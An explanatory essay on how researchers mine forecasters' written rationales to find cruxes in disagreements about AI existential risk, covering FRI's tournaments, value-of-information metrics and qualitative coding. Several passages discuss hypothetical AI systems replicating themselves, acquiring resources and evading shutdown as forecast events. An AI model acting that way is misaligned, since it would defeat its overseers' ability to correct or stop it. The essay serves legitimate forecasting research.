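# Mining written forecast rationales to find what drives disagreement about AI

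## Forecasts, written reasons and what a crux is

A forecast rationale is the free text in which a forecaster explains a numerical forecast. Tournaments and expert panels collect many rationales, and researchers mine them, by reading or with software, to find out why people give different numbers for the same question. Forecasts about AI are well suited to this because well-informed people sometimes disagree by a factor of ten or more, and many of the outcomes are too far in the future for anyone to wait and see who was right.

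One such disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work in teams on explanations meant to change other people's views.

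Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. The organisers asked for a rationale as well as a number at every stage, and ended up with more than five million words.

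Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay out on it. For questions beyond 2030 FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring: forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Good rationales won prizes too. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians, in which "experts" means the 30 or so AI specialists rather than all 80:

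| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. But people who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap may come from beliefs that have little to do with AI.

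Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no embarrassing result was going to correct them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

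Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Forecasters' track records can't settle the dispute yet either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI scored the first 38 resolved questions and found no clear relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

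### What a rationale contains

*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is a convenient example. In it, Dan Mayland talks through two questions from LEAP, FRI's standing panel on AI progress. It is an interview and is more orderly than most written rationales (one XPT participant thought that colleagues had often written theirs in a hurry), but it contains the usual elements.

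The first question is what share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and in 2030 will be in cars that drive themselves without human help, at least within set conditions. Mayland starts with the *reading of the question*, asking whether the engineering body that defines levels of automation could change its definition before 2030, and whether Tesla and Uber will publish figures as openly as Waymo does. Mayland then gives a *base rate*, a starting figure from past data, of 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024. The *evidence cited* is a Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's own numbers, from which Mayland takes a doubling every year. The *causal claims* are that city-by-city regulation and the physical work of building fleets hold adoption back, so capability builds up faster than it is deployed.

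Anyone can reproduce Mayland's forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 from two of those ingredients, the starting figure of 0.27% and annual doubling. Three doublings give 2.16%, and six give 17.28%. The expert median for 2027 was 7.3%, which is what 0.27% becomes if it triples each year instead. The experts may not have reasoned that way, but the arithmetic points to the growth rate as the source of the disagreement. Mayland guesses that the experts gave too little weight to regulators and factories. Mayland also says the forecast would change if an accident provoked a regulatory backlash, and that a single year of flat growth would make a big difference. Under the doubling assumption, a flat year would halve the 2027 figure. The background reading on Waymo's history has no visible effect on either number.

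The second question is about AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% is almost entirely due to the question's rules, which count a problem as solved only when the institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 and win approval as soon as the two years were up to count by the end of 2027. Mayland thought the chance of that was negligible. Without the rationale, a reader could mistake the 2% for doubt about AI's mathematical ability.

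Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, and there the difference seems to come from the evidence. Mayland was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. Mayland points out that forecasters who never saw the remark would approach the question quite differently.

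XPT rationales are harder to interpret because each team wrote one jointly to summarise its members' arguments, so the same document gives reasons for both high and low numbers. Hadshar quotes one team observing that even an AI trying to seize resources would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for survivors, and another imagining an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. These arguments are easy to list but much harder to connect to a particular forecast of 12% or 2%. The prizes for persuasion add to the difficulty, since the argument most likely to persuade a stranger may not be the one that convinced its author.

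### From reasons to cruxes

The term for a reason that does hold up a forecast comes from "double crux", a conversation technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien set it out for CFAR in an essay of 2017. Two people disagree about a statement A, for instance that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement, B, with three properties:

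- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true.

In the uniforms example, B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. Finding B is progress even before anyone checks it, because the two people now agree on what the question depends on.

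Sabien's *Double Crux*, a later handbook version still labelled "preliminary", links the technique to Aumann's agreement theorem. Roughly, two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge between them. XPT participants saw one another's forecasts and went on disagreeing for months. Double crux is a tool to help people in that position find the assumptions they do not share.

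Forecasters seldom hold a belief as simply true or false, so the definition needs loosening. Call the question whose forecasts differ the ultimate question, U, and let C be some other factual question. A forecaster's probability for U then splits in two:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

C is a crux for that forecaster if P(U if C) and P(U if not C) differ enough that learning whether C is true would change P(U). Suppose, using invented numbers, that two forecasters both put AI catastrophe at 15% if C is true and at 1% if it is false. One thinks C is 80% likely and arrives at 12.2%, while the other thinks it is 10% likely and arrives at 2.4%. C is a crux for both of them, and it accounts for their whole disagreement, because once they learn whether C is true they will both forecast 15% or both forecast 1%.

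A different second forecaster might also think C is 80% likely, but put the chance of catastrophe at 3% if C is true and zero if it is false, which again gives 2.4% overall. C is still a crux for both forecasters, but if it comes true, their forecasts will be 15% and 3%, further apart than before.

Something like this second pattern turned up in the XPT. A survey FRI ran after the tournament gives little support to the idea that timing kept superforecasters and experts apart, although whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time was one of the two core arguments in the team rationales and could easily have been taken for the crux. The survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from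 2% to 6%, so the gap between them grew from under two percentage points to five. The comparison is rough, because only 20-odd experts answered and the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had.

Some reasons in a rationale can be mistaken for cruxes. Writers include some of them only for completeness or to show that they did the research, and would not change their forecast if those reasons proved false. CFAR's essay gives the example of a person who spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind. Other reasons are beliefs that both sides hold to much the same degree, which cannot explain much of the gap between them, however often they appear. For example, both XPT groups expected AI to advance quickly, with median dates for an advanced system of 2046 (experts) and 2060 (superforecasters).

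Forecasters may also disagree because they use words differently. CFAR tells people to define their terms first, because clearing up ambiguity often ends the disagreement. FRI spent about six months on the definitions in its questions for the same reason, and Mayland warns that a loosely worded question may get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Differences over values are harder to spot. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because Ord was estimating the chance that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed, over a slightly longer period. People can agree on every fact about some future and still differ over whether it destroys our potential, so no discovery would settle that part of the difference.

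A belief can also lack a single crux. CFAR allows for someone with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough. Reversing one of the eight would not change that person's conclusion, so a search for the one decisive reason in their rationale will find nothing or, worse, pick a reason at random.

### The case for reading the text

The 12% and 2.13% figures alone don't show what to investigate, because they would be the same whether the experts expected faster progress or had less faith in regulators. They also don't establish that the two groups want different things done. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can name the mechanisms behind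 a decision. In March 2022, a few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are lacking.

Some critics inside the forecasting world complain that the field throws away its most valuable product, the facts that individual forecasters gather and the small models they build of how things work. Tournaments score only the numerical forecast, and with 30 or more questions to answer, it makes sense to get each one roughly right rather than write up any of them properly. The public gets a decent average and many comments of very uneven quality. The critics want forecasters to trace key facts to primary sources and publish models whose inputs readers can change. They would also like opponents to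 write up their shared view together, so that readers get the result of a debate without having to follow it.

Sceptics reply that this stretches "forecasting" to cover all research, and that rationales are expensive. They point out that people use weather forecasts without seeing how they were made. Bare numbers also provide a baseline for detecting large shifts in opinion, and they show who disagrees with whom, which helps identify where a longer conversation would be useful. The sceptics add that some of the demand for reasons may come from distrust of the forecasts, which more written explanation would not resolve.

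These replies defend the number, but they don't show that we can do without the reasons. They are also weaker for AI risk than for weather, where forecasters have a long record. Reasons can also improve the number itself, because only they show whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a fugitive is in a certain house at 70%. If they worked from the same tip, their combined estimate should stay at about 70%. If they started from even odds and used independent evidence, it should be about 84%.

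The obstacle is the amount of text, since reading five million words once takes more than 300 hours at 250 words a minute. FRI had research assistants summarise the XPT text, and they found three recurring subjects: how fast AI would progress, whether its makers could align it with human values, and whether people would choose to deploy dangerous systems. Karger cautioned that the researchers' own understanding of the debate had shaped the summary.

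Researchers have since tried several other ways to find cruxes in text. Some code rationales by hand against a codebook, a set of written definitions of each reason, and compare high forecasters with low ones. Others use software to score how a forecaster reasons, or to detect which claims support or attack other claims, a technique called argument mining. Cognitive maps diagram the causes and effects that a text's author asserts, and language models can now compare whole sets of rationales and report where they differ. In the adversarial collaboration that followed the XPT, FRI asked forecasters directly how particular answers would change their numbers. With any method that works from text, researchers still have to check whether the beliefs it finds would change the forecast.

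## Measuring whether a belief is a crux

The plainest check is to ask the forecaster for P(U), P(C) and the conditional forecast P(U if C). The other conditional forecast then follows by arithmetic:

P(U if not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

If P(U if C) equals P(U), then C is not a crux for that person, however much they have written about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public release of data and code, gives the example of a forecaster with the alias Eve. Eve gave a 3% chance to AI catastrophe and a 15% chance to a set of costly and harmful cyberattacks by 2030, many of them relying on AI. Eve's forecast of catastrophe was still 3% on the assumption that the attacks happened.

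Other beliefs would move a forecast slightly, or move it a lot but only in unlikely circumstances. Researchers need a scale to compare them.

### Value of information

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used two such scales for FRI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Value of information (VOI) applies to a single forecaster. It is the uncertainty in the forecast now, minus the uncertainty the forecaster expects to have left after learning whether C is true:

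VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))]

H is entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. FRI gets the same number from how much a forecaster expects their log score to improve. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

In FRI's example, a forecaster named Alice puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%. Alice sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would move to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy of Alice's forecast is 0.2173 now and would average 0.2128 after learning the answer, so the VOI is 0.0045. Learning the answer to U would remove all 0.2173, so this question's VOI is about 2% of the maximum. FRI reports that percentage as well as the raw VOI because the maximum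 varies between people, from about 0.24 for a forecaster at 25% to 0.0034 for one at 0.1%.

Ranking cruxes by likelihood ratio instead of VOI would ignore how likely the crux event is to happen. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the event is if U comes true than if it doesn't, and it determines how far a forecaster should move once the event has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster at 1% would move to 50% after an event to which they give one chance in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is 99 and the VOI is 0.0007. Another event has a 20% chance of happening and would move the same forecaster only to 3%. Its likelihood ratio is about 3, but its VOI is 0.0017, more than twice as high. FRI calls alarming events "red flags", whether or not anyone expects them. They are useful to know about, and people often call them cruxes in conversation, but most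 of them will probably never happen and so will never change anyone's forecast.

One weakness of VOI is that it treats a very low probability as near-complete knowledge. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, and that probabilities are not always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one face and three more faces that might have one. You could reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident you are that a star will come up, but four in six when asked whether one could. Similarly, a forecaster might answer 0.1% because of good evidence or out of a habit of answering low when there is none, and VOI would be the same in both cases.

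### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies to a pair of forecasters. Call their forecasts a and b. FRI measures the disagreement between them, D, by asking what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right, and adding the two gains together:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b))]

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer to C is known:

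VOD = D(now) − [q × D(if C) + (1 − q) × D(if not C)]

The forecasters usually disagree about the probability of C too, so q is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability. FRI calls C a convergent crux if VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. FRI uses logarithms because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

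| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| P(U if C) | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 |
| P(U if not C) | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| P(U) | 20% | 1% | 19 |

C is a crux for both A and B. Its value of information (VOI) is 0.020 for A and 0.0028 for B, which is 9% of A's maximum and 11% of B's. They also disagree about C by a factor of four, so anyone reading their rationales would probably conclude that C is what divides them.

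A and B's disagreement about C explains less than half of the 19-point gap between their forecasts. If B accepted A's 40% for C and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise only to 2.5%, leaving a gap of 17.5 points. If A accepted B's 10% instead, A's forecast would fall to 12.5%, leaving 11.5 points. Most of the gap comes from their conditional forecasts, that is, how dangerous each thinks the world is with C and without it.

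Yet the VOD is 0.103, or 39% of the initial disagreement, which makes C a good convergent crux. The compromise probability for C is about 21%, so C will probably not happen, and in that case A comes down to 10%. If C does happen, the two end up further apart than they started. VOD therefore measures whether the answer to C is likely to reduce disagreement. To measure how much of the present disagreement is about C, we need the swap in the last paragraph.

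The size of the reduction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 19 to 13.8, a reduction of 27% rather than 39%.

### FRI's adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI collected these numbers from 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would shift their own. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) recommends this format for such disputes, with rival schools negotiating bets that stake their reputations. Philip Tetlock also worked on the FRI study. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed account of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

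The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, but three put it at 10% or lower.

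FRI chose these small groups for their disagreement and willingness to cooperate, so their medians don't represent superforecasters or AI researchers in general. To see how much the rankings depended on who took part, FRI repeatedly drew random samples from each group and ranked the cruxes again each time. Only a few cruxes kept the same rank. Among the sceptics, even the top question outranked each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples, and much of the order below it was noise.

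Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the debate happened on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to come up with cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

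Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. They also looked at suggestions from a sister project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), in which AI experts arrange informative questions into simplified networks of probabilities. Each fortnight FRI turned about 11 of the best ideas into "flash" forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent no more than ten minutes on each. FRI wrote four other questions more carefully, three of them reworked flash questions, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. Of the 37 questions, 36 were about events by 2030, and the other was about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

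### Which questions were cruxes

The table gives results for nine of the questions about 2030. The VOI columns show the median forecaster's VOI in each group, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column shows the median VOD across the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, as a percentage of each pair's current disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | VOI, concerned | VOI, sceptics | VOD |
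|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Computing needed for top performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| Median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
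| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to AI alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| US implements at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

For each side, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to follow their peers blindly. More likely, participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, some persuasive evidence must have appeared. If so, the question is only a proxy for that evidence, which nobody has specified.

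The strongest convergent crux was self-replication, with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, named by FRI as the likely evaluator. Counting its flash and one-hour versions together, this question reduced expected disagreement more than any other in 49 of the 121 pairs. The median pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Blake gave the event a 15% chance and would hardly move, to 0.22% if it happened and 0.196% if it didn't. Yael gave it 31.5% and would move to 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't. As with forecasters A and B, the gap widens if the event happens and narrows if it doesn't, and one forecaster does nearly all the updating.

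FRI calculates that the 22.7-point gap between Blake and Yael would narrow by an expected 1.22 points. It gets this figure by applying the 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point. Either way, more than 90% of the disagreement would remain. The same question would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%.

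Choosing the best question separately for each person gives higher figures. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum VOI, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking the top score from 37 mostly hasty forecasts also tends to select large errors.

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median forecaster in both groups. They included faster US growth, a requirement to test AI systems before deployment, and a partisan split over AI, all common subjects in public debate. More surprisingly, another was about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Both groups considered this idea important to the risk. But the question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations by 2030, and participants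 objected that these would be easy to produce or that the result would depend entirely on who judged them. A question can therefore have a VOI of zero because it tests a belief poorly, even if the belief matters a great deal.

Wording was also a problem for the best crux. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others for advanced models that depend on specialised hardware. By human standards, they said, meeting it would take a team of engineers. Alex Lawsen, commenting on the report, pointed out that people may imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts will then differ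 even if they would react identically to the same event.

The sceptics' low figures partly reflect how improbable they thought these events were. The median sceptic gave the self-replication finding only a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. When FRI recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, this question rose from eighth place to second.

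### Can people forecast their own changes of mind?

All of this depends on the conditional forecasts, and FRI acknowledges that no one knows whether people make such forecasts accurately. FRI discarded 13 sets of answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. Answers are incoherent, for instance, when P(C) × P(U if C) is larger than P(U), which would make P(U if not C) negative. Participants also revised P(U) during the study, so the same person may have started from different values of P(U) on different cruxes.

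Coherence alone doesn't make an answer reliable. In one flash question, FRI asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. If these happened, concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 37%. When FRI asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point of 25%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Presumably some participants thought a disaster would frighten governments into acting.

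The questions about US policy were even less stable. In the flash version, which required four of the 12 policies, the concerned group's median probability was 65% and the sceptics' was 15%. In the one-hour version, which required five, the medians were 36% and 50%. The VOD went from −7.1% to almost zero. The higher threshold might explain why the concerned group's median fell, but it can't explain why the sceptics' median more than tripled.

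FRI's prompt was ambiguous too. It asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which could mean the effect of the event alone or everything its occurrence would imply about the world. Most participants seem to have chosen the broader reading. Someone whose forecast rises if they assume new AI regulations pass may well think the regulations help, but that governments would pass them only if something alarming had happened. VOI measures how informative an event is, and we can't infer from it whether the event would make the world safer.

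### How far the forecasts moved

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

Even that small convergence came more from the news than from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously, or that they themselves had thought harder about regulation. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Yet when asked directly, concerned participants had often said that new policies would not change their forecasts much. In the flash question on US policy, their median forecast was 20% if the policies were adopted and about 23% if they weren't.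 Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency. It involves only a few people, and a shift in public mood differs from the adoption of four particular policies. Still, it is a rare chance to compare what people said would change their forecasts with what did, and the two didn't match well.

One sceptic raised their forecast tenfold for a reason that follows from the arithmetic of VOI. They had said on a call that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that anyone who expects to raise a forecast should already have done so. Their original forecast was one in a hundred million, so the revision doesn't affect the medians. The same logic limits how much any sceptic can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to being at 1% or higher later.

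Firm positions are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026), about 34% of the scholars reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 scholars had completed their projects, so the sample leaves out people who gave up on their opponents.

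### Explanations for the disagreement

FRI designed the study partly to answer critics of the XPT, who suspected that its participants had failed to agree because they hadn't engaged with each other or hadn't understood the arguments. A closing survey gave little support to this explanation. Both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that sceptics saw extinction as a long chain of unlikely steps and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be difficult and why companies might be careless. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

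The report's summary calls this "moderate evidence" against the explanation, while its conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems more accurate. FRI concedes that being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly shallow kind of understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The evidence is better for the sceptics, who put in a median of 80 hours, more than twice as long as the concerned group, and heard the case for concern from several outside experts.

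FRI also concluded that different expectations about the years to 2030 weren't the main reason for the disagreement, since no single question accounted for more than about 5–10% of it. But FRI didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several events together, so a combination of cruxes might explain more than any single one. The best question may also not have been among the 37. And two people could agree about everything that happens by 2030 and still expect different things between then and 2100.

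More evidence supported the hypothesis that the groups disagreed about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and possibly a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

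The groups also came closer together when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, or median wellbeing below four out of ten because of AI:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

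The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes this as a sign that the groups differ more over when things will go wrong than over whether they will, but that is only partly right, because the question changed in severity as well as in time. Widening the definition while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from over a hundred to about five. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% in the sceptical group. A reader of FRI's summary objected to the emphasis on extinction for a similar reason. They broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely, so a question about extinction would make them look more sceptical than they were. The same reader found the question about AI replacing humans hard to interpret, because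 it was unclear whether people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers, or gradually turn into AIs themselves, would count.

The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about most things, including AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One concerned participant, Teshi, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a low probability of extinction, while concerned forecasters multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low probability of survival.

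This may be the most interesting of the four explanations, but it is also the least measured. FRI bases it on observations, mostly from rationales, forum posts and calls, and on the finding that each group would learn most from its own peers. No forecasting question tested whether a sceptic who came to trust long theoretical arguments would then forecast 20%, and it is hard to see how to write one that resolves by 2030.

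## Reading and coding rationales to compare high and low forecasters

FRI's staff read what sceptics and concerned participants wrote, and inferred how each group reasons from the patterns they noticed. A different reader might have noticed other patterns. Qualitative coding, a standard method in the social sciences, makes such readings easier to check. Two or more people decide whether each text contains each reason on a fixed list, then count how often each reason appears.

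### How coding works

Suppose researchers want to know why experts disagree about whether AI will help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They have a few hundred rationales, each with a probability attached.

Researchers first choose which rationales to read. Those from the highest and lowest quarters of the forecasts should give the sharpest contrast, but some from the middle are also useful, because a reason that goes with high forecasts should appear there at an intermediate rate. The researchers also hide the probabilities from the coders, because someone who knows that an author answered 80% will tend to read an ambiguous remark about DeepMind as optimism.

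Next they write the codebook. They read a small batch of texts, list the reasons they find, and define each one, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. "Mentions a company announcement" is a poor code, because one forecaster may cite an announcement as proof and another may bring it up only to dismiss it. "Treats a company announcement as evidence that a solution is near" is better. The coders then test the definitions on a pilot batch, argue about the texts they coded differently, and revise the codebook.

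Two coders go through the remaining texts without consulting each other. The share of texts on which they agree is a misleading measure of how well the codebook works, because even people answering at random agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here is an illustration with 100 texts and one reason:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
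|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: absent | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 of the 100 texts. Each marks the reason present in 40% of texts, so by chance they would both mark it present in 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and absent in 36% (0.6 × 0.6), for a total of 52% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means agreement no better than chance.

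At the same rate of agreement, kappa is much lower for rare reasons than for common ones. If two coders read 100 texts, and both find a reason in two, neither finds it in 88, and each alone finds it in five, they agree on 90% of the texts but kappa is only 0.23. Short rationales each contain only a few reasons, so most reasons in a long codebook will be rare.

Expert coders don't necessarily agree either. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article at issue, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. They had worked through ten pilot cases to refine the guidelines, but kappa for their highlights still averaged 0.24 across 76 combinations of case and article,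 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

It is harder to agree on which words to highlight than on whether a text contains a reason, so people who code forecast rationales should agree more often than the specialists did. But Xu and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to missing context, which affects these coders too. The specialists wanted to know, for instance, which of several allegations was the main one. A coder who reads that "the rules make 2027 impossible" without knowing the rules of the Millennium Prize has much the same problem.

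Once the coders have settled their differences, the researchers compare how often each reason appears in the two groups. Suppose a reason appears in 40% of the high forecasters' texts and 20% of the low forecasters'. With about 70 texts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 20-point difference runs from roughly 5 to 35 points. Testing 20 reasons at the usual 5% threshold will also produce, on average, one "significant" difference even if the two groups are equally likely to give each reason. Even a real difference in the reasons people write down may not be what drives their forecasts.

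### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

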